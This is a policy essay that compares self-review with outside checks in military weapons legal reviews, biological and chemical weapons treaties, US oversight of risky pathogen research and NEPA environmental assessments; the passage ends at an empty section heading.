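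The disputes that did become public mostly concern weapons that reviewers passed. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that lasers for use against people would be lawful, even though they can blind. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. This shows that governments may later ban a kind of weapon that passed legal review, even if the reviewers read the law of the time correctly.

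The other well-known dispute concerns a Norwegian 12.7 mm "multipurpose" bullet, designed to pierce a target such as a vehicle and then explode. The ICRC objected that the bullet could also explode inside a person, and that states had renounced small explosive projectiles in an 1868 declaration because of the suffering they cause. Norway and the United States defended the bullet as ammunition for use against equipment. Much of the disagreement was about the bullet's expected use, since soldiers who carry such ammunition may well fire it at people. A government that reviews its own bullet chooses how to describe its expected use, and the outcome of the review depends on that description.

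These two cases cannot reveal how often reviewers go wrong, since weapons that ministries quietly dropped seldom cause public disputes.

### The case for secrecy

Governments have a serious reason to keep reviews secret. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that reviews "inherently deal with classified material" about how weapons perform and how troops use them. An enemy could exploit, for example, a review's finding that a missile cannot reliably tell a tank from a bus in heavy rain. Dutch and American reviews also contain manufacturers' commercial secrets. Boulanin mentions that states may also avoid sharing test results for fear of liability.

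Secrecy is much easier to justify for test data and operating limits than for totals. A ministry could publish how many weapons it reviewed in the past ten years, and how many it approved with conditions, without revealing technical details such as a missile's range. In a country that does two or three reviews a year, an annual total of refusals might reveal which weapon failed, but a ten-year total would disclose much less.

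States have so far been more willing to publish their review procedures than their results. Denmark released its review regulation in 2018, and Australia issued a public guide in 2024. Britain held a forum in 2015 at which fourteen states compared their methods, partly in private. Sharing procedures may improve the reviews of governments that already want to do them well, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether a particular government follows its own.

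### When the weapon is software

A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell can assume that the next shell will behave much like the ones engineers tested. AI makes that assumption less safe. Buchan describes systems whose actions their developers cannot always explain, so a good test record might be "more luck than judgement". A system may also have learned from data that does not reflect the place where soldiers will use it. An enemy could deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle.

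Reviewers then have to rely more on test results, which are weaker evidence than they seem. A targeting system with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent trials. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, all of them resembling real combat. Boulanin notes that no general pass mark exists. Whether recognising the right target 80 per cent of the time is good enough depends on the target, the surroundings and what happens in the other 20 per cent.

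Buchan puts the burden on engineers to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict it to defensive use or simple surroundings, or insist on direct human control. If no such condition would be enough, the state should not deploy it. He imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but badly at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of those limits. At a meeting of experts in March 2023, several participants similarly said that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which the reviewer approved a weapon.

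Software also changes after approval. Buchan thinks a weapon needs a new review only after a material change. Reprogramming a defensive cyber tool to pursue attackers into their own networks would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. British policy is to review a system again after "any change" in its use or capability.

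Buchan's threshold is easier to apply, but it works best when somebody decides to make the change and recognises its importance. A routine update to target-recognition software could alter which people a weapon attacks, yet the procurement office might see it as maintenance. A system that keeps learning in the field may change without anyone deciding to change it. The Australian approach seems safer in those cases, though continuous testing would strain even the few states that can afford to test such systems once.

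Some of the most consequential military AI only helps people choose targets. Israel's Lavender system marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and its Gospel system identifies buildings as possible targets. Human analysts and officers then decide what to attack. Buchan argues that both systems are means of warfare and need legal review because they feed directly into targeting. British policy likewise requires lawyers to review software for processing target data. American policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general, so software that only recommends targets might not need review. Article 36 does not bind Israel, but Israel says it favours legal reviews.

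The United States has added a second check for some autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain systems before formal development and again before troops received them. The directive also required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. Senior officials whose approval is required have more power to stop a project than a lawyer who can only give an opinion. But they also have more reason to want the weapon, and they answer to the same department. The department wrote the directive and can amend it, much as an AI developer can amend its safety framework.

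### Review in place of a treaty

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Legal reviews of new weapons come up constantly in these talks. Jevglevskaja, who attended in 2019, remarked that a newcomer might easily conclude that most of the states there conducted such reviews conscientiously.

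Opponents of a new treaty can argue that it would duplicate existing law. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful in places where civilians are present, and a review applies that rule to a specific design and its test results. A treaty would need a general definition of autonomous weapons, which might ban a harmless defensive system and miss a dangerous one that nobody had foreseen. Israel said at the talks in 2016 that reviewing new weapons was the best way for a state to ensure that it used only lawful ones.

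The argument would be stronger if most states reviewed their new weapons. Boulanin considered that the small number of states with a known review procedure "seriously undermined" the ability of Article 36 to control autonomous weapons. Some delegations have also objected that national reviews have limited value without common standards. Two states could review the same drone in good faith, disagree about the acceptable error rate, and reach opposite decisions about fielding it. India has been sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil have questioned their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

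The laser case points to a more basic limit. Reviewers apply existing law and have no authority to ban a weapon just because it would make the world worse. Governments that want to forbid even accurate machines from choosing human targets have to agree on a rule. A reviewer could forbid this today only by reading the Martens Clause as a prohibition in its own right, a reading the United States rejects.

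In 2026 supporters of a treaty came close to starting negotiations. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating new law. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November launch those negotiations.

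The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker decision. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block any decision. At about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were still considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, but the Associated Press story that ABC News carried gives the same account of the result.

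National review therefore remains the main legal check on a new autonomous weapon before a state uses it. Unless a future treaty provided for inspections, defence ministries would still apply its rules to their own weapons through the same internal reviews. The rules would at least be clearer. A lawyer can tell more easily whether a weapon falls under a specific ban than whether it would cause "unnecessary" suffering, and a minister would find it harder to overrule the lawyer's conclusion.

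## Who checks dangerous biological research?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the kind of specific ban that campaigners want for autonomous weapons, leaves each state to police itself. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then ran the largest known biological weapons programme. Countries also rely on self-review at home, where universities and research funders do much of the checking of experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous.

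### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. A United Nations (2025) background document lists their other main duties, which include destroying any weapons they have, not helping anyone else get them, and taking "any necessary measures" to prevent them at home.

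Whether something counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep dangerous microbes for vaccine research, but only in types and quantities that fit that research. Analysts call this the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that it extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. It also means an outsider often can't tell a breach from lawful work without knowing what the laboratory intends.

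The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange yearly returns about themselves, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as defence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the members filed, according to the preprint of *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (2024). CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie's report from a treaty meeting, gives 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, or about 60 per cent of members.

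In August 2025, Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, said that 102 returns had arrived so far that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024 (*The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, United Nations transcript, 2025). He also said that the number of members that had never filed a return had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35.

The growth fits Chayes and Chayes's view that states often fail to report because they lack capacity. Since 2022 the unit had run 55 training activities for officials from 145 member states. National officials told the unit they lacked staff, time and any legal power to demand information from other ministries. Far more states file these returns than are known to review their weapons under Article 36, even though members still dispute whether filing is compulsory. One likely reason is that somebody counts the returns and offers help to states that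 don't file.

It is much less clear that the returns are accurate or that anyone uses them. States withheld 65 per cent of the 2025 returns from the public. Other governments can read them all, but in a survey of about 60 national officials, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other states' returns, and only 7 per cent said they did so regularly. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also points to doubts about completeness and a lack of analysis. Feakes told the meeting that states had not designed the returns to test compliance. A government with a secret weapons programme can leave it out of its return, as the Soviet Union did.

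### The Soviet programme

About a year after signing the convention, the Soviet leadership secretly expanded its biological weapons work. It created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Nobody outside Russia can properly check that figure, but other defectors and later foreign visitors confirmed that the programme was enormous.

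The disguise was good because vaccine makers use much of the same equipment, and some Biopreparat institutes did real civilian work. Most employees knew only their own part of the programme. Alibek recalled believing that the United States was secretly doing the same thing, so even people who knew about the treaty could see the work as self-defence.

An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to scientists in the United States in 1988, and several of them found it plausible. One of these scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team showed that most victims had lived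 or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The decisive evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. The Soviet Union had filed confidence-building returns since 1987 without disclosing the programme. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin, and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

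A programme with tens of thousands of staff therefore stayed hidden for well over a decade. The chance of exposure in any one year was very low, and a smaller programme would have been easier to hide. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member.

The convention may still have done much good. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie says it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many commentators feared. That is plausible, but generals had other reasons to avoid these weapons, which act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed.

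### What chemical inspectors can find

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 looks like the obvious comparison. Its members must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations on site. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, while no one can make a similar statement about biological weapons.

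Inspectors are much better at confirming what a state declares than at finding what it hides. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition activist Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Syria joined the convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. Syria's recent change of government did more for inspectors' access than the treaty had.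 A news digest from IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, quotes South Korea's ambassador to the OPCW calling the political changes there an "unprecedented opportunity" to settle the matter.

The chemical inspection system is also hard to copy for biology. Armies need chemical agents by the tonne, so inspectors can look for and measure the factories, deliveries and storage depots involved. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can quickly destroy its stock if inspectors are on their way and regrow it later from a tiny sample. Biological inspections would probably catch fewer cheats than chemical ones and would intrude on many more innocent laboratories. They could still make cheating harder, because a state would have to keep its staff, records and purchases consistent with a false story.

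### Verification talks in 2026

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol with inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, as CBW Events recounts. Members did not return seriously to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus.

The group has not agreed on inspections. Its members broadly agree that a review conference in 2027 should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. In February 2026 they disagreed about whether the text should mention "legally-binding" measures and which treaty duties verification should cover. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, although the United States also held out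 on several points in August.

Delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, so the percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. At the annual meeting of members in December 2025, they could not even adopt a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that controls on exporting biological materials and equipment remained "deeply contested". The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and even if it succeeded completely, states would still be checking themselves for years.

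### Inside the laboratory

American universities have had their own biosafety committees since the 1970s, when scientists worried about the new techniques of genetic engineering. An institution that takes money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for such work must have a committee of at least five people, two of them from outside. The lead researcher describes the planned experiment, and the committee judges whether the laboratory, safety equipment and training are adequate. It can approve the work, demand changes or refuse.

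The committee mainly asks whether the work is safe for staff and neighbours. Later rules also addressed whether it should be done at all. A 2014 policy required institutions to check whether research involving any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins was "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate science whose results somebody could readily misuse to cause serious harm. In 2017 the US health department added a separate review for projects that might create or use enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

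| US rule | Who decides that it applies | Who reviews | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on genetic engineering, from 1976 | The lead researcher first, then the committee | The institution's biosafety committee | The committee and, for a few types of experiment, NIH |
| Dual-use policy, 2014 | The lead researcher flags the work; a panel at the institution decides | The same panel, which drafts a plan to reduce the risk | The institution, or the funder by withholding money |
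| Enhanced-pathogen framework, 2017 | The agency that funds the work | A panel in the health department | The funding agency, after hearing the panel |
| Policy of July 2026 | Researchers and universities first | A new board, independent of the funding agencies | The government, by refusing or withdrawing money |

A biosafety committee is not purely internal because it has outside members, but the institution chooses them and employs most of the other members. The institution also earns money from the grants under review. This arrangement doesn't meet the definition of external verification.

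There is little public evidence on how well the committees perform, and most of it is old. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and published the results as *Mandate for Failure*. Many did not supply usable minutes, and some had apparently seldom or never met. The group opposed much of this research and wanted to find fault, but a committee that meets regularly can easily prove it by sending its minutes. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post new minutes online, which should allow somebody to repeat the survey properly. Researchers could then check whether a committee met and what it asked, but they would need other evidence to judge whether its decisions were sound.

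### Three projects in four years

By early 2022, more than four years after the framework began, the federal panel for enhanced pathogens had considered only three projects. Scientists may propose very little work of this kind, or funding agencies may not have been referring projects that the panel should have seen.

A January 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave some reason to suspect the second possibility. Agencies had to refer projects that were "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use enhanced pandemic pathogens. The GAO found that the health department had not set a clear standard for that phrase, so agencies might fail to refer risky projects. It also criticised the department for telling the public and researchers too little about who sat on the panel and how they applied their criteria. The framework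 did not cover privately funded work.

Two cases show how much depended on the first decision. NIH judged that the framework did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. As a precaution, NIH told the group to report immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. The health department's inspector general found in 2023 that a progress report due in September 2019 had arrived almost two years late and that NIH had been slow to follow up. NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report one such result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH said the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.

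In 2022, Boston University scientists published an experiment on a modified coronavirus. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved it. An official at the NIH institute that funded some of the team's research said the scientists should have discussed the experiment with the institute first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to consult the institute. The federal government did not consider the experiment in advance because the university and the institute disagreed about who had funded what.

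Government reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. A separate federal programme licenses and inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helps run the programme and also operates such laboratories. In 2014 a mistake at one of them may have exposed dozens of CDC staff to anthrax. The GAO reported in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw.

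### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration wrote a single policy to replace the 2014 and 2017 rules, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to pause funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen harmful new properties. The replacement appeared in late July 2026, almost eleven months late.

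According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research, the policy covers all pathogens instead of a fixed list and bars federal money for seven kinds of research. An independent board takes over reviews from the funding agencies. Violators can lose their federal funding and be banned from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. In a statement quoted in Salgado's *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya promised "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that could make biological agents more harmful.

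Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. As of September, 40 projects that officials had halted in 2025 were still on hold. The policy does not cover privately funded research, which the administration wants to regulate through a new act of Congress.

For federally funded laboratories, the new board comes much closer to external verification than a university committee or a funder does. But researchers and universities must still identify the projects that could cause serious harm and assess the risks and benefits before applying for a grant, so the board may never hear of a project if the scientists running it consider it harmless.

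Suppose that 100 projects deserve scrutiny, researchers flag 60 of them, and the review board stops or fixes 90 per cent of those, or 54. A perfect board would stop or fix only 60, but the original board would stop or fix 81 if researchers flagged 90. A government that wants to catch more dangerous work should therefore put at least as much effort into getting projects flagged as into improving the board.

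Researchers have reasons not to flag a project, since a review can delay it by months and perhaps lose them the grant. The threat of a five-year ban encourages them to flag it, but only if someone is likely to notice the omission. Honest scientists will also miss cases, because some experiments become dangerous only through an unexpected result.

### What the scientists reply

Many scientists think the new policy endangers research more than the old one endangered the public. Huxiu quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 halted projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a dangerous pathogen. Broad wording makes it harder for researchers to escape the rules through a technicality,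 but it also covers work of this kind, and a board that has to read hundreds of harmless files has less time for the few dangerous projects.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will complicate the new ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice.

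Scientists also argue that only someone who knows a pathogen well can predict what a change to it might do, and that a general official would tend to approve whatever sounded routine and block whatever sounded frightening. This is a strong reason to put working scientists on the review board, but a much weaker reason to let the head of a project decide whether the board reviews the project. A specialist from another university could make the same judgement without having a grant at stake.

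The board could check a random sample of the proposals whose authors said the rule did not apply, which would not add much to the burden. If it read 200 and found no mistakes, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of such proposals were wrongly excluded. Even that rate might be too high for very rare and very dangerous experiments, so the board would need to sample more heavily in the fields that worry it most.

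## Do environmental assessments change what gets built?

Outsiders can read environmental assessments, which they can seldom do with weapons reviews or a federal panel's decisions on pathogens. American agencies have published them under NEPA since the early 1970s. *Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2012, 191 of the 193 UN members had their own assessment law or had signed an international agreement on the subject. Evidence about the effects of assessments is much scarcer than the assessments themselves. *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (Emerson and Baldwin, 2019) concluded that after 50 years scholars had only a limited understanding of what NEPA had achieved.

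### From exclusion to decision

An American agency that wants to build, fund or permit something first decides how closely to look at it. If the project belongs to a category the agency has already declared harmless, such as routine building repairs, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion" and studies it no further. If the agency is unsure about the effects, it writes a short environmental assessment. It then either issues a formal finding that the effects will not be significant, which ends the review, or writes a full environmental impact statement. An agency that expects significant effects can start with the full statement.

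To prepare a full environmental impact statement, the agency announces the project and asks the public what it should study. It then publishes a draft that compares its proposal with alternatives, including doing nothing. Citizens, companies and other agencies comment on the draft, and the agency responds in a final statement. Finally, it issues a record of decision, which names the chosen option and any measures to reduce the harm. The agency responsible for the project runs every step and may still choose the most damaging option it considered.

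Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022), in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, estimate that 1 per cent of the about 50,000 decisions made under NEPA each year involve a full environmental impact statement. Most research on the law's effects concerns these 500 or so decisions.

Agencies have good reason to avoid the full process, and they often do so by promising measures, such as restoring a wetland, that bring the expected harm below the "significant" level, so that they need to write only a short assessment. Mandelker, in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (2010), calls this the "strategy of choice" for complying with NEPA and questions whether the law should allow it. But Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) points out that the project is still less harmful, even if the planner changed it to avoid paperwork.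 Studies of full statements miss this benefit, as well as the loss when an agency gives up a useful project, such as thinning a forest to prevent fires, because the review would be too much trouble.

### Thirteen oil and gas fields

The most direct evidence that full environmental impact statements change projects comes from Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*. They studied 13 statements for large oil and gas developments in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming, completed between 2004 and October 2014. For each development, they compared the predicted impacts of the original proposal with those of the plan the agency approved. Comparing each project with an earlier version of itself avoided the problem of careful volunteers.

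Predicted emissions of nitrogen oxides and of coarse and fine airborne particles fell by at least 23 per cent. Some of the largest reductions were in the area of land the projects would disturb. Most of the improvement came between the draft and final statements, when agencies were reading and answering comments, and little came afterwards. Impacts fell further where the agency considered more alternatives.

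The timing is some evidence that comments matter, but agency staff also had about a year and a half between the draft and final statements to improve the plan themselves. The finding about alternatives is harder to interpret because an agency may examine more options when its original plan is crude or unpopular, and such a plan also has more room for improvement.

Ruple and Capone accept that other laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, may have caused part of the fall, as may changes in technology and market conditions, but they judge that these factors cannot explain all of it. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of similar projects that went ahead without a statement. Companies may also have proposed more than they needed. A company that needs to emit 80 tonnes of a pollutant could propose 100 and then agree to 80, which the study would record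 as a 20 per cent improvement even though the company gave up nothing it needed.

In *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* (Ruple and Capone, 2016), the same two researchers examined 16 regional land-use plans. The average area open to drilling on the least restrictive terms was 26 per cent smaller under the approved plans than under the old rules, and the area open to unrestricted off-road driving was 67 per cent smaller. The predicted number of wells barely changed, partly because companies can reach oil and gas under a protected area by drilling sideways from outside it.

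These results are weaker evidence for NEPA. Agencies revise land-use plans to change the rules, so the comparison mixes the effect of planning with the effect of assessment. More than 99 per cent of the cut in off-road driving was already in the drafts, before anybody could comment. Ruple and Capone also tested 14 measures without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive, and they call their results preliminary. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped fund the work but had no part in the analysis.

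A third study comes closer to having a comparison group. In 2005 Congress excluded certain oil and gas wells from assessment. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) covers all 176 drilling decisions that one federal office in Wyoming made under NEPA from 2011 to 2014. The office wrote no full environmental impact statements for oil and gas in those four years. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the totals above them.

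| | Excluded from assessment | Short assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 94 | 82 |
| Wells approved | 310 | 958 |
| Well pads | 224 | 697 |
| Acres initially disturbed | 2,415 | 4,260 |
| Acres per well | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Wells per pad | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Wells that skipped the assessment disturbed about 75 per cent more land each. The true gap may be larger, because 43 of the 94 exclusions left out pipelines, power lines or other facilities that the wells would probably need. Pads had the same number of wells with or without an assessment, so the extra land must have gone to bigger pads, longer roads or other facilities. Critics of the exclusions had instead warned that companies would scatter wells they could have grouped together.

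Other differences between the projects still limit this comparison. The average exclusion covered three wells and the average assessment covered twelve, so a new road served fewer wells in the excluded projects. The types of well may also have differed, and a deep oil well usually needs a larger site than a shallow gas well. Officials also had some choice between the two routes, and the government's auditors found that field offices often preferred an assessment for politically controversial projects.

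Only one of the 82 assessments ended with the office rejecting every proposed well. If assessment changed these projects, it mostly changed their layout.

### Why other researchers found less

Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004), in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, reviewed earlier research on what environmental assessments achieve and reached the more pessimistic conclusion that they play only a limited role in decisions about whether to approve a project and how to design it. Their main explanation is that specialists hand over a report and assume that better information will produce a better decision, while officials decide through bargaining and compromise. They hypothesize that assessments do more good indirectly, by giving residents a voice and gradually changing how officials and companies think.

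Emerson and colleagues describe an American study of several hundred statements on proposed wilderness areas (Ginger and Mohai, 1993), which also found that the process had little influence on agencies' decisions. They note that this may differ from the oil and gas results because Congress makes the final decision about wilderness, whereas the agency that writes an oil and gas statement also decides on the project. A drilling plan may also be easier to adjust, because an agency can move a road or require cleaner engines without giving up the project.

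Mandelker's reading of the literature falls between the two, with most studies finding a "moderately positive" effect. He considers Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the most careful of them. Taylor attributed NEPA's successes to outside pressure and to environmental analysts who had some independence and influence inside their agencies. Legal Planet gives the example of an agency full of dam engineers that has to hire fisheries scientists to write about fish, and these scientists then argue for the fish in internal meetings. This supports the view that professional norms can make self-review honest, though in Taylor's account the analysts also needed outside pressure.

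The Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA from within the US President's office, evaluated the law in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). It called the law a success because it had made agencies examine the consequences of their actions and had let the public take part. But it found that agencies sometimes consulted people only after they had in practice made up their minds, and that some treated the assessment document as an end in itself. Because the Council was judging a programme it ran, and relied heavily on the opinions of people who worked with the law, its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

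### Did the predictions come true?

The oil and gas studies measure predicted or permitted harm, not what later happened to the air and land. Very few researchers have checked the actual effects. In *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987), Culhane reported on a check of 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Fewer than a third of the forecasts were clearly close to what happened, but few were clearly wrong, mainly because many were too vague to test.

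The best-known national figures come from Australia. In *Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) compared numerical predictions with monitoring data and found an average accuracy of 44 per cent, so the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about two. Accuracy was lower, at 33 per cent, where the impact was more severe than predicted. Only about 3 per cent of the impact statements he considered had monitoring data good enough to test their predictions.

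Errors of this size do not invalidate the American finding of a 23 per cent fall in predicted emissions. If a model predicts twice the true emissions for both the original and the revised plan, the percentage difference between them stays the same. But it is a serious problem if the agency overestimates how well its remedies work, or if nobody carries them out. Most participants in the Council's 1997 review wanted agencies to monitor actual impacts once a project was under way, but NEPA does not generally require this, so there is little evidence on whether environmental assessment reduces real harm.

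### What comments and lawsuits add

Congress may have intended NEPA to be purely self-administered. Mandelker finds some indication that legislators expected agencies to judge their own compliance, without court review. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, add that nobody mentioned judicial review of the environmental studies in the legislative debates. Judges began reviewing the studies within a couple of years anyway.

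Public comment and lawsuits depend on each other. Suppose a biologist tells an agency that its draft ignores a salmon run. The agency has to respond in the final statement. If it doesn't, the biologist's allies can show a judge the unanswered comment instead of proving from scratch that the study was poor. The judge cannot order a greener project but can block the work until the agency repairs the study. During that delay, costs can rise, budgets can change and the government can lose an election.

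The Elk Creek Dam shows how much delay can matter. The Army Corps of Engineers won in the Supreme Court in 1989, but opponents kept challenging its environmental study. The Corps never finished the dam, although no court had ruled that the dam itself was too harmful to build. In 2008 the Corps cut a notch through the partly built structure to let fish pass.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that plaintiffs who feared a catastrophe from a federal experiment have generally relied on NEPA. In 1984 a judge stopped University of California scientists from releasing genetically engineered bacteria on crops, because the National Institutes of Health had approved the test without an adequate assessment. They ran the test in 1987, after further government review. A 2008 lawsuit in Hawaii against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, failed because the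 judge found the American contribution too small to count as a major federal action. NEPA would also not cover a privately funded American laboratory that needs no federal permit.

Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects for which agencies completed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28 per cent of them in court before construction, and 89 per cent of those cases included a claim under NEPA, so about one project in four faced a NEPA lawsuit. The litigation rate was nearly two-thirds for solar energy, 50 per cent for pipelines, 38 per cent for wind energy and 31 per cent for transmission lines.

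Critics say the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies write for judges instead of for the officials who have to decide. Most of the 423 statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 were under 15 pages long, whereas statements now commonly run to hundreds of pages. In its 1997 review, even the Council complained of "litigation-proof" documents that took more time and money without necessarily being better. The high rate for solar projects is a problem for NEPA's defenders, because opponents are using an environmental law to delay a replacement for fossil fuels.

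Defenders reply that lawsuits are rare among the 50,000 decisions made each year and often have merit, and that critics blame NEPA for delays with other causes. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny analysed more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020. The level of review, type of activity, region and starting year together explained only 25 per cent of the variation in how long decisions took. The researchers trace many delays to short budgets, staff turnover, slow applicants and other laws. Fear of lawsuits could account for some of the remaining 75 per cent, however, so the result does not prove them right. They also say that this fear causes delay and unwieldy documents.

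Rushing a draft can also delay the final plan. Agencies had to supplement defective drafts for three of the 16 land-use plans. They had produced those drafts 31 per cent faster than the others, but finished the plans about a year later on average. Three cases are only weak evidence, however.

The critics seem right about large energy projects, where lawsuits are common enough that any sensible agency will plan for them. But lawsuits do not usually stop these projects. Bennon and Wilson found that the energy sectors, which had more private finance than transport, also had more litigation and more cancellations, but shorter permitting times and a higher share of completed projects.

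### American rules since 2025

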